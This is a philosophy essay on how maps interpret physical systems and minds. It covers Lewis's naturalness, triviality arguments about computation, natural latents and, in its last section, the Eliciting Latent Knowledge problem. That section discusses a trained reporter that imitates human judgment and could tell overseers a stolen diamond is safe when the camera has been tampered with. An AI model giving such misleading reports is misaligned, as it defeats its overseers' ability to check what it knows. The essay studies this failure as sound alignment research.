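2. A theorem that Leon Henkin proved in 1949 guarantees that a consistent theory of this kind has a model, meaning an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. The identity of the objects in the model doesn't matter, so we can use the numbers from 0 to n − 1.
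3. Since there are finitely many numbers, we can specify what each word stands for by a list. Let m be the number of connectives in all the lists together.
4. Now compare m with the total length of the definitions in the intended interpretation. If m is smaller, the numbers win.

Henkin's method names an example of everything the theory requires to exist. Suppose a theory has two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". We name the dog "Fido" and the other thing "Betsy", and add the sentences "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog". Then we let "Fido" refer to 0, "Betsy" to 1, and "dog" to the set that contains only 0. Both original sentences are then true, even though the interpretation involves no dogs. Because the method doesn't start from the intended interpretation, we can't assume that its result is longer than the intended one, as we could with the shuffled interpretation.

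The number m is enormous, but it depends only on the platitudes. The length of the intended interpretation also depends on how many levels the physical world has. Williams imagined worlds that look the same as ours from the quarks up but in which the quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of smaller ones still. Lewis located perfect naturalness at the bottom level, so each extra level makes the definitions of "dog" and "table" longer. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 10²⁰ and that the intended interpretation takes 10¹⁵ connectives in a world that ends at quarks. If each further level doubles the length of the definitions, the interpretation in terms of numbers is the shorter one after 17 levels. It eventually becomes shorter even if each level adds only a little.

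Williams called such worlds Pythagorean. People in them talk and act exactly as we do, yet Lewis's theory implies that their names for one another do not refer to people. (Some third interpretation might score better than the one with numbers, but the intended one would still not score best.) It is very hard to believe that the structure of matter below the quarks could affect whether names refer to people. Our own world might be Pythagorean too, since nobody knows which of the two lengths is greater here.

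Using Kolmogorov complexity, which Williams mentions as an alternative to counting connectives, may make the problem worse. A program can contain the platitudes, try every way of assigning the first n numbers to the words, and print the first assignment that makes all the sentences true. It would take extremely long to run, but it is hardly longer than the list of platitudes. Like the clock-reading map, it already contains the structure that the world was supposed to supply. Comparing the map's length with the theory's, as Millhouse does with machines, would reveal this. But in a Pythagorean world the intended interpretation is even longer, so it would fail the same comparison.

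### Which assumption to give up

The first questionable assumption is that a community's platitudes allow for only finitely many things. The philosopher Timothy Bays pointed out that this is in tension with using the construction, since anyone who uses it accepts arithmetic and therefore infinitely many numbers. Williams conceded that the argument may not persuade people about their own language, but thought we could still apply it to the language of someone else who has no opinion about numbers.

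Global descriptivism is a more promising target because it uses so little evidence. Numbers don't cause anything, so requiring names to refer to things that cause people to use them would exclude Williams's interpretation at once. Instead of adding this requirement, Lewis preferred to treat causal connections as part of the description that a referent has to satisfy. But Henkin's method can satisfy a description that mentions causes as easily as any other. Williams doesn't rely on causes because they seem to explain the reference of names and simple predicates much better than the meaning of words such as "very". That is a serious problem for a theory of language, but it matters less for a map used to interpret a sensor, where the causes are easy to trace.

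Williams also considered keeping Lewis's framework and changing what counts as natural. In the later paper he sets out three ways to do this.

The first option is to treat some properties of chemistry, biology and geology as perfectly natural. Definitions of things like dogs and tables could then start from those properties, and extra layers below the quarks would not lengthen them. But someone has to decide which sciences qualify. If psychology does, belief might turn out to be a basic property, and we would no longer be explaining it in other terms. The same problem arises for a theory of implementation if computer science qualifies. If "storing a 1" is a natural property, the restriction will select the right map for a laptop, but only because we built the answer into our list of natural properties.

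A second option is to take "more natural than" as basic instead of defining it by length. On this view, green is simply more natural than grue. But we have to rank whole interpretations, not just single properties. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, differ over "rock", "tree" and "human". For "rock", A is more natural than B, and B than C. For "tree", the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A then beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. With lengths, we could avoid this by adding them up for each interpretation, but a ranking alone contains no quantities to add.

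The third option drops the link to metaphysics and measures simplicity by definitions in English. This makes "dog" and "table" as simple as anything can be, but it also biases every interpretation towards the concepts of English speakers. Williams imagines that the French use "vert" for a slightly bluer range of colours than English speakers call "green". The measure would still favour translating "vert" as "green", because English has a short word for that range and none for the bluer one. It would do worse with creatures whose surroundings contain nothing that English has words for. English speakers can also use the word "that" to point to almost any property, including a shuffled one.

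Each of these repairs has a drawback. Williams also discusses explaining what words refer to by what thoughts are about. If a speaker's thoughts are already about a particular square and the colour red, conventions can connect the sentence "that square is red" to those thoughts, which leaves little room to shuffle what its words refer to. But this doesn't explain why the thoughts are about that square, and the example of Ann's cupboard shows that thoughts can be shuffled too. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* modifies Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, so that they no longer require perfectly natural properties. Other researchers use statistical methods to look for natural variables.

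### Similar states in physical systems

A theory of implementation needs a weaker restriction than a theory of language does, because the map has to group the states of only one device. In *Triviality arguments against functionalism*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) proposed that the physical states a map groups together must be physically similar.

How much this excludes depends on what counts as similar. If any two states in a group must be more alike than any two states in different groups, the gate with two voltage ranges fails. Its low voltages run from 0.2 to 0.7 volts and its high voltages from 1.0 to 1.5, so two low voltages can differ by 0.5 volts while a low one and a high one differ by only 0.3. A weaker requirement is that no state in one group lies between two states in another. The gate meets this requirement, and so does the reading of the warming rock as a latch, which needs only a single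 cut-off between T and T+1 degrees. The readings of the rock as a NOT gate and as a counter fail, because each gives the same label to T and a temperature above T+1, but a different label to T+1.

The restriction also excludes a map that penalties on length and speed did not. When a laptop runs a four-state machine, the clock-reading map is both short and fast. But it breaks the rule because it gives the same label to every fourth tick of the clock and other labels to the ticks in between.

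Many real computations break it too. A counter with eight memory cells stores 127 as 01111111 and 128 as 10000000, which differ in every cell, while 128 and 129 differ in only one. A program that reacts when the count is between 120 and 130 therefore treats very different physical states alike. A circuit that checks whether the number of 1s is even is an extreme case, because changing any single cell puts the pattern in the other group. The encrypted computer is similar. With 101 as the key, 714 decrypts to 1, but its neighbours 713 and 715 both decrypt to 0.

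We could handle the counter by requiring similarity only within each memory cell, where high voltages resemble one another, and letting the map define larger groups from the cells. This follows Lewis's idea of building less natural properties from more natural ones. But if the map may combine cells in any way, it can perform computations of its own. Similarity restricts only what the map starts from, so limits on length or running time have to prevent this.

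### Computations in different materials

Similarity seems to conflict with one of the main attractions of computational descriptions, that they apply across materials. The same program can run on silicon chips or brass gears. Functionalists hold that the same is true of minds, and that a creature with no brain could be in pain if its states were related in the right way. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block finds it plausible that whatever physical state we match to a Turing machine state, some possible device runs the same machine without being in that physical state.

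The restriction creates no conflict if it applies to one device at a time. The map for the chip groups voltages and the map for the gears groups positions, and a voltage need not resemble a gear's position. The two devices implement the same machine because each has an acceptable map to it. Only a single physical definition of "storing a 1" for all possible devices would have to list every material, and that list might never end.

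However, some single devices store the same bit in different materials. A computer with virtual memory may keep a page as electric charge in its memory chips, then move it to a magnetic disk. The bits don't change, but a charged cell and a magnetised spot are not much alike. A strict rule against mixed groups would therefore exclude ordinary computers. A graded penalty like Lewis's is milder, because adding "or a spot magnetised in this direction" lengthens the definition only once, however long the program runs. Listing the rock's states as Putnam did, by contrast, adds an entry for every minute.

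The charge and the magnetised spot must be similar in a way that we can identify before we choose the map. If playing the same role in the program were enough, the restriction would again allow maps like Putnam's, because his states also play the same role under his map. The states he labels A are all followed by states he labels B. The computer does have a similarity that we can identify beforehand, because the disk's electronics turn the magnetised spot into a voltage, and the processor receives the same kind of signal from either source. Nothing in the rock responds to s₁ and s₃ in one way and to s₂ in another.

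This version of the restriction groups states by their effects on some other part of the system, so the result depends on which part we choose. For a laptop, the processor is an obvious choice. In a brain, two regions that receive signals from the same neuron might respond differently, one to how often the neuron fires and the other to exactly when. The two regions would then give different groupings of the neuron's states, and both groupings would be natural.

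## Conditions on information in place of a simplicity score

Grouping a neuron's states by how another region responds to them amounts to asking what information that region receives. Two recent proposals also use information to decide which maps are acceptable. Each sets conditions that a map either meets or fails, so nobody should have to decide how much longer a map may be in exchange for greater accuracy. One concerns when a physical system computes, and the other when we can translate one mind's concepts into another's.

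### The robust mapping account

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini argue that a system implements a computation only if its physical states carry the same information about the unfolding computation, neither more nor less, as the computational states they map to. They call this condition physical-computational equivalence. One way to write it is

Pr(h | p) = Pr(h | f(p)) for every physical state p,

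where f is the map and h is any fact about the course of the computation, such as which state came before or how many steps have gone by. For example, a memory cell might hold a 1 at any voltage from 1.0 to 1.5 volts. It meets the condition if knowing the exact voltage doesn't help anyone work out what the program did earlier or will do next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two further conditions. Every value of every variable in the computation must have corresponding physical states in some part of the system, and the physical transitions must map onto the computational ones. Kersten (2026) explains in the book review *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* that a description meeting only these two conditions is weak. If it also meets equivalence, it is robust, which is enough for implementation. A strong description also requires that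 an agent could use the system to compute.

### Why the warming rock fails

The rock that warms from T to T+3 degrees "computes" as a NOT gate if we group its temperatures after the fact. Equivalence rules this out as follows:

1. The map sends T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1.
2. Someone who knows only that the current label is 0 can't tell whether this is the first 0 of the run or the second.
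3. Someone who knows that the temperature is T+2 can tell that it is the second.
4. The temperature therefore carries information about the run that the label lacks, so the map fails.

If all four steps are equally likely, the temperature gives two bits about which step the run has reached, and the label gives one. In a run of 1,000 steps, the temperature would give about ten bits and the label still one. By contrast, a real NOT gate wired to itself has the same voltage at its first 0 as at its five-hundredth.

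This argument works only if we count the position in the run as part of the computation. If only later states mattered, the rock would pass, because under this map every 0 leads to a 1.

Jack Copeland objected in 1996 to maps constructed after the fact. He argued that in a genuine description, we fix the labels first and then use the computation to predict the system's later states. Equivalence lets us recognise the rock's map as bad without asking when someone constructed it.

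It also excludes Chalmers's system with a clock and a dial. His automaton could reach state A from either B or D, so the label A doesn't determine the previous state. But if the clock is at step 3, a dial setting of 1 means that the previous state was B, and a setting of 2 means D. Kersten reports that the book rejects an argument modelled on Chalmers's because it violates equivalence, although it meets the other two conditions.

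When a laptop runs a four-state machine, the map that reads the laptop's clock is short and fast, but it also fails. The clock shows how many times the machine has gone round its cycle, which can't be determined from the machine's state. A map that reads the right variable in the laptop's memory passes.

### Choosing the physical variables

Whether a map passes depends on what we include in the physical state. A chip warms up as it runs, so we could read the step number from its complete physical state, just as we can from the rock's temperature. We therefore have to leave out the chip's temperature and apply the condition to the voltages that store the data. The account allows this because it lets a system have many physical features that play no part in the computation.

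But someone could use the same freedom to rescue an absurd map. Suppose a candle burns down steadily, and we record only whether the number of whole centimetres burned is odd or even. This record alternates between two values, and we can't tell from it how many steps have passed, so we can map it to the NOT gate without violating equivalence. To reject the map, we'd have to argue that "odd or even" is not a genuine physical variable of the candle, which brings back something like Lewis's naturalness.

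The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski considered a similar tactic, in which a critic dismisses inconvenient states as irrelevant to the computation. He thought it unpromising because leaving states out could break the match in information. But in the candle's case, leaving out the total length burned produces the match.

A strict reading of equivalence would also exclude ordinary computer memory. The charge in a typical memory cell leaks away until the computer refreshes it, so the exact voltage gives a slight clue to how recently the program wrote the bit. We can sensibly ignore such a small difference, but then we have to choose a tolerance.

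Even without any tricks, a candle that burns past four marks seems to qualify as a counter from 0 to 3. This may be harmless. In *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, Anderson and Piccinini (2017) concluded that modest claims about computation in ordinary objects amount to little more than noting causal similarities between those objects and the most primitive computing processes. In their later book, they go further and deny that every physical system computes something.

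### Objections from the Brains Blog symposium

In a 2024 Brains Blog symposium on the book, Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, doubted that we need a general test for computation. The book compares the claim that everything computes everything to the claim that a block of marble already is every sculpture one could carve from it. Curtis-Trudel preferred a comparison with counting cards. We don't need a universal rule for which counts are legitimate, because we can choose the units that suit our question. He would treat equivalence similarly, as a restriction that may serve some scientific purposes better than others.

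Anderson and Piccinini reply that a pile has a definite number of parts once we specify how to divide it, so the different counts all describe the pile objectively. They add that a concept alone doesn't fix the division, since a thousand cat statues arranged in the shape of a cat are also one cat statue. They argue that Putnam's groupings capture nothing about a system's physical structure or dynamics.

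This seems right about the rock, but it doesn't remove the need for a purpose. They deny that a physical system has only one correct computational description, and say that a robust implementation of one computation may contain robust implementations of simpler ones. Someone explaining a particular behaviour still has to choose among these descriptions, much as Curtis-Trudel recommends.

Danielle Williams (not the Williams who criticised Lewis) objected in *It takes two to make a view go right* (2024) that the book is presented as giving a single account of computation in artefacts and organisms but uses two. It uses the robust mapping account for artefacts. For brains, it uses Piccinini's older mechanistic account, on which a computer is a mechanism with the function of computing. Williams thought these were rival answers to the same question.

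The authors replied that the two accounts work together, with the mapping conditions determining whether a system performs a computation and the mechanistic account determining whether performing it is the system's function. This division is reasonable, but it means the information conditions alone can't identify the computation a brain is supposed to perform. Kersten wonders whether the mechanistic account has become obsolete, and how the new one fits the way neuroscientists build and use computational models.

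Miłkowski also worried that a mechanism too large for anyone to operate would fail the requirement that an agent be able to use the system. The authors agreed, but pointed out that such a mechanism could still meet the robust conditions and so count as computing. Their usability requirement also recalls Aaronson's waterfall, because it requires the system to do all the computing and leave none to whoever encodes the inputs or reads the outputs.

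Equivalence reduces the number of readings available for some devices. In Shagrir's gate with low, middle and high voltages, the output is high only when both inputs are high. Suppose we read both middle and high as 1, so that the gate computes OR. We can then tell from a high output that both inputs were 1, but we can't tell from the label 1 whether only one was. This reading fails, and the AND reading fails for a similar reason. A reading that keeps all three ranges separate can pass. But swapping 0 and 1 on an ordinary two-range gate doesn't change which voltages we group together, so equivalence can't settle whether that gate computes AND or OR.

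### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who make the same predictions but may think about the world in different terms. A latent variable is a quantity that an observer infers and doesn't see directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural, relative to some observed parts of the world, if it meets two conditions:

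- Mediation: once we know the latent, the parts are independent, so learning about one gives us no further information about the others.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent from any one of the parts alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is approximately natural. We can estimate it from any moderately large region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed motions of the molecules in one region don't help us predict the motions in a distant region.

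One of their examples is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent once we know the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because we can usually tell from the second batch. On average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain, nearly all from coins that are close to fair.

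The same coin shows how the conditions work against each other. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. In the table, the redundancy error is how uncertain we remain about the latent after seeing only the second batch, and the mediation error is how much information the batches still share once we know the latent. All figures are approximate.

| What the latent records about the first batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
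|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.9 |
| Whether heads or tails came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| The share of heads, in bands of one tenth | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| The share of heads, in bands of one hundredth | 2.8 | under 0.1 |
| Every flip, in order | 720 | 0 |

A label that never changes fails the mediation condition, which rules out the uninformative map that scores best on simplicity. A complete record of the first batch fails the redundancy condition. So does a gerrymandered latent such as whether the number of heads was odd, because the second batch reveals almost nothing about it.

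None of the latents in the table does well on both conditions, though, so we have to decide how much of each error to accept. This is much like having to choose the exchange rate between length and content. Longer batches would allow narrower bands, but we would still face the same trade-off.

An earlier version of the theory allowed latents that remain partly random even when we know all the observations. Wentworth and Lorell found that version's guarantees less satisfying, and they thought they had proved that whenever such a latent exists, one without the randomness also exists, at least approximately. According to an update to the online version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open.

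### When one latent determines another

The central theorem connects a latent that meets the mediation condition with one that meets the redundancy condition. Suppose that Λ makes two parts independent to within ε_med bits, and that we can recover Λ′ from either part to within ε_red bits. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is how uncertain we remain about Λ′ once we know Λ. The reason is that anything we can learn from either part alone is information the parts share, and all the shared information goes through Λ. For the coin, ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058, so the bias determines which side came up more often to within about 0.12 bits.

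Wentworth and Lorell use this to determine when one observer, Alice, can be sure of translating her latent into the terms of another, Bob. They assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, that they make the same predictions about those parts, and that each one's latent makes the parts independent. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

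If her latent is natural, the guarantee follows from the theorem above. To see why her latent has to be natural, suppose Bob uses the first part itself as his latent. This is allowed, because once we know the first part, the second can't give us any more information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of the first part. Bob could equally have used the second part, so her latent must also be a function of the second part, and this is the redundancy condition.

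If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the natural latent is unique up to relabelling. For example, Alice might record a gas's temperature in Celsius, while Bob records it in Fahrenheit or uses an arbitrary code word for each temperature. Unlike the robust mapping account, this theory gives us a way to match the labels. Since both observe the same gas, Alice can note which code word Bob uses when she reads 20 degrees.

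But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the relabelling is. Bob could store an encrypted temperature, and his latent would still be natural. Without the key, Alice might need an enormous dictionary. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) acknowledges a related gap in the theory, which explains a lot about what information a mind needs to pass around but much less about how to represent it.

The latent is also unique only for a given choice of parts. Adragna, in an online comment, pointed out that any collection of dogs contains a huge number of natural latents. All the dogs share some features, but the grey dogs with three legs share further ones, as do the members of many other subsets. The theory doesn't determine which of these latents a mind will use.

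The result is sensitive to the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines what happens when their predictions agree only approximately and treats this as a potential weakness in the theory. As the title indicates, mixing even a tiny amount of another distribution into an observer's predictions can make the result fail.

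*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives a partial remedy, using a weighted average of several models of stock prices. If "market conditions" is a natural latent for the average and remains natural however we change the weights, then it is natural for each model. If one of the models returned random prices, "market conditions" would not remain natural as the weights changed, so the paper's theorem would not apply.

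### Concepts that fail the conditions

Some ordinary facts are not natural latents for the evidence we have. Suppose it rained yesterday with probability one half, and two witnesses each report correctly nine times out of ten. Their reports are independent once we know whether it rained, so rain meets the mediation condition. But a single report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it rained, so rain fails the redundancy condition. Bob could predict the reports just as well as Alice by using the first witness's report as his latent. Alice could then know Bob's latent exactly and still be wrong about the rain one time in ten.

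The theorem is about what Alice can guarantee for every latent Bob might use. The Bob she actually meets may still think about rain exactly as she does, so the conditions can fail for the intended map even when a good translation exists.

More evidence can also make a concept natural. If each part contains reports from 25 such witnesses, the majority in either part will be wrong less than one time in a million, and rain satisfies both conditions almost perfectly.

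A reader of *The Plan* suggested that other concepts, such as love and humour, depend on how human minds work and so may be less natural for AI systems than for humans. If so, an AI system might predict human behaviour well without having a variable that corresponds to love or humour.

Extra witnesses do not help with a fact that left only one trace, such as an event that only one camera recorded. If the footage is in one part of the evidence and nothing in the other part bears on the event, the event fails the redundancy condition, however clear the footage is. Overseers most need an AI model's help with facts that leave few traces they can see, and those facts are the least likely to meet the conditions.

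## Length and speed penalties on an AI's translator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI model to report a theft hidden from its overseers by a tampered camera, which was their main example. They considered penalising the length and running time of the map that turns the model's internal state into answers. Either penalty can select the wrong map, even when nobody has gerrymandered the candidate maps.

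### The diamond in the vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many locks, motors and other devices, which are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast video looks good to people.

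However, a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture of the room in front of the camera, can produce an equally good video. Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough system might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use what the predictor already knows. To forecast what the camera will show after the tampering, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. They did not define knowledge formally, but roughly, they counted the predictor as knowing a fact if some part of its computation reliably tracks the fact and this makes its forecasts more accurate.

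"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposed adding a reporter to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It is an interpretation map that we train instead of writing ourselves. We can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, for instance by letting a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. We hope that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

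### Two reporters that agree in training

To see what might go wrong, suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. One variable might be the voltage on a wire and another whether the diamond is in the room. People have their own Bayes net, with different variables.

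A direct translator calculates each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks which of the three descriptions fits them.

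A human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person would conclude from them. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* stresses that such a reporter need not aim to please anyone. The reporter reaches an answer by reasoning much as a person would, which may be easier to learn than extracting the answer from the predictor.

| What happens in the vault | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
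|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | Someone covering the camera | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera without leaving a sign and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first three rows, where both reporters give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues tried to collect data on which the two would differ. Someone could secretly plan an attack on the vault, carry it out, and label the video correctly even though it would fool other people. AI assistants could also teach people more about how the vault works. But every label would still depend on something people could understand with the help available to them. So a simulator of a sufficiently well-informed person would give the same answers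 as the translator in all these cases.

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposal with a game. A "builder" suggests a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely the situation. The counterexamples therefore show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

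### How a regulariser would decide

A regulariser is a term that we add to a training objective to penalise some property of a solution. For a reporter r, training then minimises

loss(r) + λ × penalty(r),

where the loss measures how bad r's answers are on the training data, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. If the translator and the simulator have the same loss, the one with the lower penalty wins, however small λ is. The difficulty is making the translator the winner.

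This assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. If a person mislabels a video, the simulator reproduces the mistake while the translator contradicts it. Suppose each contradicted label costs 1, and a share e of the labels are wrong. The translator then wins only if

e < λ × (penalty(simulator) − penalty(translator)).

For example, if λ is 0.1 and the penalties are 0.05 for the simulator and 0.03 for the translator, the right-hand side is 0.002, so the translator still wins if people mislabel one video in a thousand. Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside, partly because a penalty that favours the translator allows for some of them. They also suggested ways to reduce mistakes, such as rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. But if the penalty favours the simulator, the right-hand side is negative, and the translator loses even with perfect labels.

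### Penalising length

We might expect the direct translator to be shorter than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world and a procedure for reasoning from a video to a conclusion. The translator only needs definitions of human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables. It can locate a diamond without storing what people believe about thieves, cameras and locks, because the predictor has already computed what the thieves, cameras and locks will do.

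The translator's advantage might be even greater if we trained a separate reporter for a single question. The translator would need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need most of the human model, since almost anything in the video could be a clue. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that even one trustworthy answer would be useful, because we could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

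Nobody can compute description length exactly, so training has to use a substitute. The sample code in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper treats the choice of measure as unimportant, on the grounds that essentially all such measures have the same weakness.

The weakness is that the simulator's length depends only on the human's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose we ask how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator only has to define a person in terms of those. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a solid object. It gets longer still if the predictor represents atoms or fields. At some point the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even if we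 only ever ask one question. Williams found a similar weakness in Lewis's theory of reference, where extra levels of matter below the quarks lengthen the right definitions but not the absurd ones.

Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example is unrealistic, and that it can't continue forever because the physical world is finitely complex. A predictor's concepts could also be broader than ours. For instance, it might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without any variable for what a particular person believes. They worried most that a predictor might not use anything people would recognise as concepts. They noted that researchers could identify some of the computations inside large language models but not many others. This makes a long translator more plausible than the physics example does, but we can't estimate its length from this.

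One reader objected that the simulator should grow along with the predictor. A larger predictor comes with a larger computing budget, which could also be used to run AI assistants that teach people more about the world. The simulator would then have to contain everything those people had learned. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he wasn't sure it would continue indefinitely, because there may be a limit to the complexity of what people can learn through science. The assistants might also share their parameters with the predictor, in which case the simulator could use much of their knowledge without storing it.

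Borrowing can also make the simulator much shorter. A predictor that forecasts videos of people needs to model how people think and act. If the reporter can use that model, the simulator only has to find it and feed it the video. The relevant length is then K(simulator | predictor), which could be far smaller than K(simulator). We could try to stop the reporter from borrowing, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a simulator with its own model of a human might still be shorter than the translator.

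### Penalising running time

We could also penalise the reporter for the computation it uses. The simulator has to reason through the human's model to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator might be able to look up the answer. But looking up answers could also be slow if the predictor is large enough. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator might have to examine a great many of them.

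The simulator's running time is less fixed than its length. Generating events from a Bayes net is easy, since you start with the causes and choose each effect according to its probabilities. Inferring the causes from a video can be far harder, because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Forty yes-or-no variables already have over a trillion combinations. The predictor has to do difficult reasoning of this kind to make its own forecast, and the translator can reuse the results, but the simulator has to do the inference from scratch in the human's model.

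Christiano and colleagues imagined that the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover. An attacker might use flaw 9 while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. To see how much time the translator might save, suppose that an attack can combine any three flaws, which gives 161,700 possibilities. The following costs are only illustrative:

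- An easy question takes the simulator one run of the human's model, or 10⁸ operations.
- A hard question requires a run for each combination of flaws, or about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations.
- The translator examines one in a thousand of the predictor's variables for every question, at one operation each.

With 10¹³ variables, the translator needs 10¹⁰ operations per question. It is a hundred times slower than the simulator on easy questions, but about 1,600 times faster on hard ones. If we penalise average running time, the mix of questions determines which reporter gets the lower penalty.

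| Variables in the predictor | Operations per question for the translator | Share of hard questions above which the translator wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 0.06% |
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | 62% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁴ | It never wins |

As the predictor grows, we therefore need more hard questions, or harder ones. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, training doesn't include enough of them. The simulator can then reason perfectly well within the human's model in a fixed amount of time, so the translator becomes slower than the simulator once the predictor is large enough.

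Adding questions that are hard to answer from the video helps only if the predictor has computed the answers and the people who provide the labels know them. Recovering a message from encrypted text is extremely hard, for instance, but if the predictor can't do it either, the translator has no result to reuse. Secretly planned attacks are promising because the attacker knows which flaws to look for, and the predictor may have had to compute this to forecast the video.

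Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one for length, because they couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would keep the translator faster than a model of a human. Christiano later explained that we can plausibly keep producing problems that take more and more computation, but it is less clear that we can keep producing ones that require a longer and longer model of a human.

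But the penalty selects the translator only if it is faster than every other reporter that gives the right answers in training, not just the simulator. In the example with 10¹³ variables, suppose one question in a thousand is hard. The translator averages 10¹⁰ operations and the simulator about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. A reporter that simulates a human on easy questions and translates on hard ones averages only about 1.1 × 10⁸, if it can tell them apart with little computation. An undetectable theft might look like an easy question, because the video shows a diamond safely on its pedestal. The mixed reporter would then wrongly answer that the diamond is there.

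Christiano and colleagues would still have counted such a reporter as progress, because it would have to contain a direct translator somewhere, and they hoped another technique could extract it. They thought the hardest part might be finding any task that a reporter does best by translating.

### Translating the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues made both counterexamples more precise using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Every other cell dies or stays dead.

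In this thought experiment, people live in the grid but can observe only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They don't know about cells, so they explain the changing counts in terms of objects. In their theory, type A objects have size 4 and stay still, and type D objects have size 5 and move diagonally. "Active" regions grow and shrink at random and emit a type D object on 2% of steps. The predictor instead represents the individual cells. It assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts, and uses the rest to forecast new counts.

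Suppose we ask for the probability that a D will be at a certain place at a certain time. The translator has stored the pattern of cells that makes up a D, a glider of five live cells in a three-by-three square. It adds up the probabilities of the histories in which this pattern appears at that place and time. The simulator instead extracts the counts from each history, works out which objects people would infer from them, and adds up the probabilities they would give to a D being there.

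The translator's length mostly depends on the stored patterns, and the simulator's on the rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues argued that the patterns get longer in direct proportion to the number of cells in an object, while the rules grow more slowly. They gave no figures, so suppose for illustration that a pattern of n cells takes n bits, one for each cell. Suppose also that the rules for one type of object take 400 + 10 log₂ n bits. The 400 bits cover how it moves, decays and collides, and the rest allows for the larger numbers needed to describe a larger object. The two lengths are equal when

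n = 400 + 10 log₂ n,

which gives n ≈ 489.

| Cells in the object's pattern | Translator (bits per object type) | Simulator (bits per object type) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (a glider) | 9 | 432 |
| 100 | 100 | 466 |
| 489 | 489 | 489 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 533 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 599 |

With these figures, a length penalty selects the translator if objects are the size of gliders and the simulator if they are bigger than a square about 22 cells wide. If the fixed part of the rules took 4,000 bits instead of 400, the simulator would become shorter than the translator at about 4,120 cells.

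The length of a pattern's description may not grow in direct proportion to the pattern's size. Suppose only one pattern of a given size behaves as a D does. A program could then store the rules for a D's behaviour and try every possible pattern until it found the one that followed them. This version of the translator contains the same rules as the simulator plus a short search procedure, so the two reporters would be about equally long. The search would be too slow to use, since there are 2⁴⁸⁹ possible patterns of 489 cells, but description length doesn't include running time. The counterexample therefore works best against a penalty that considers only reporters fast enough to use, as any practical training method must.

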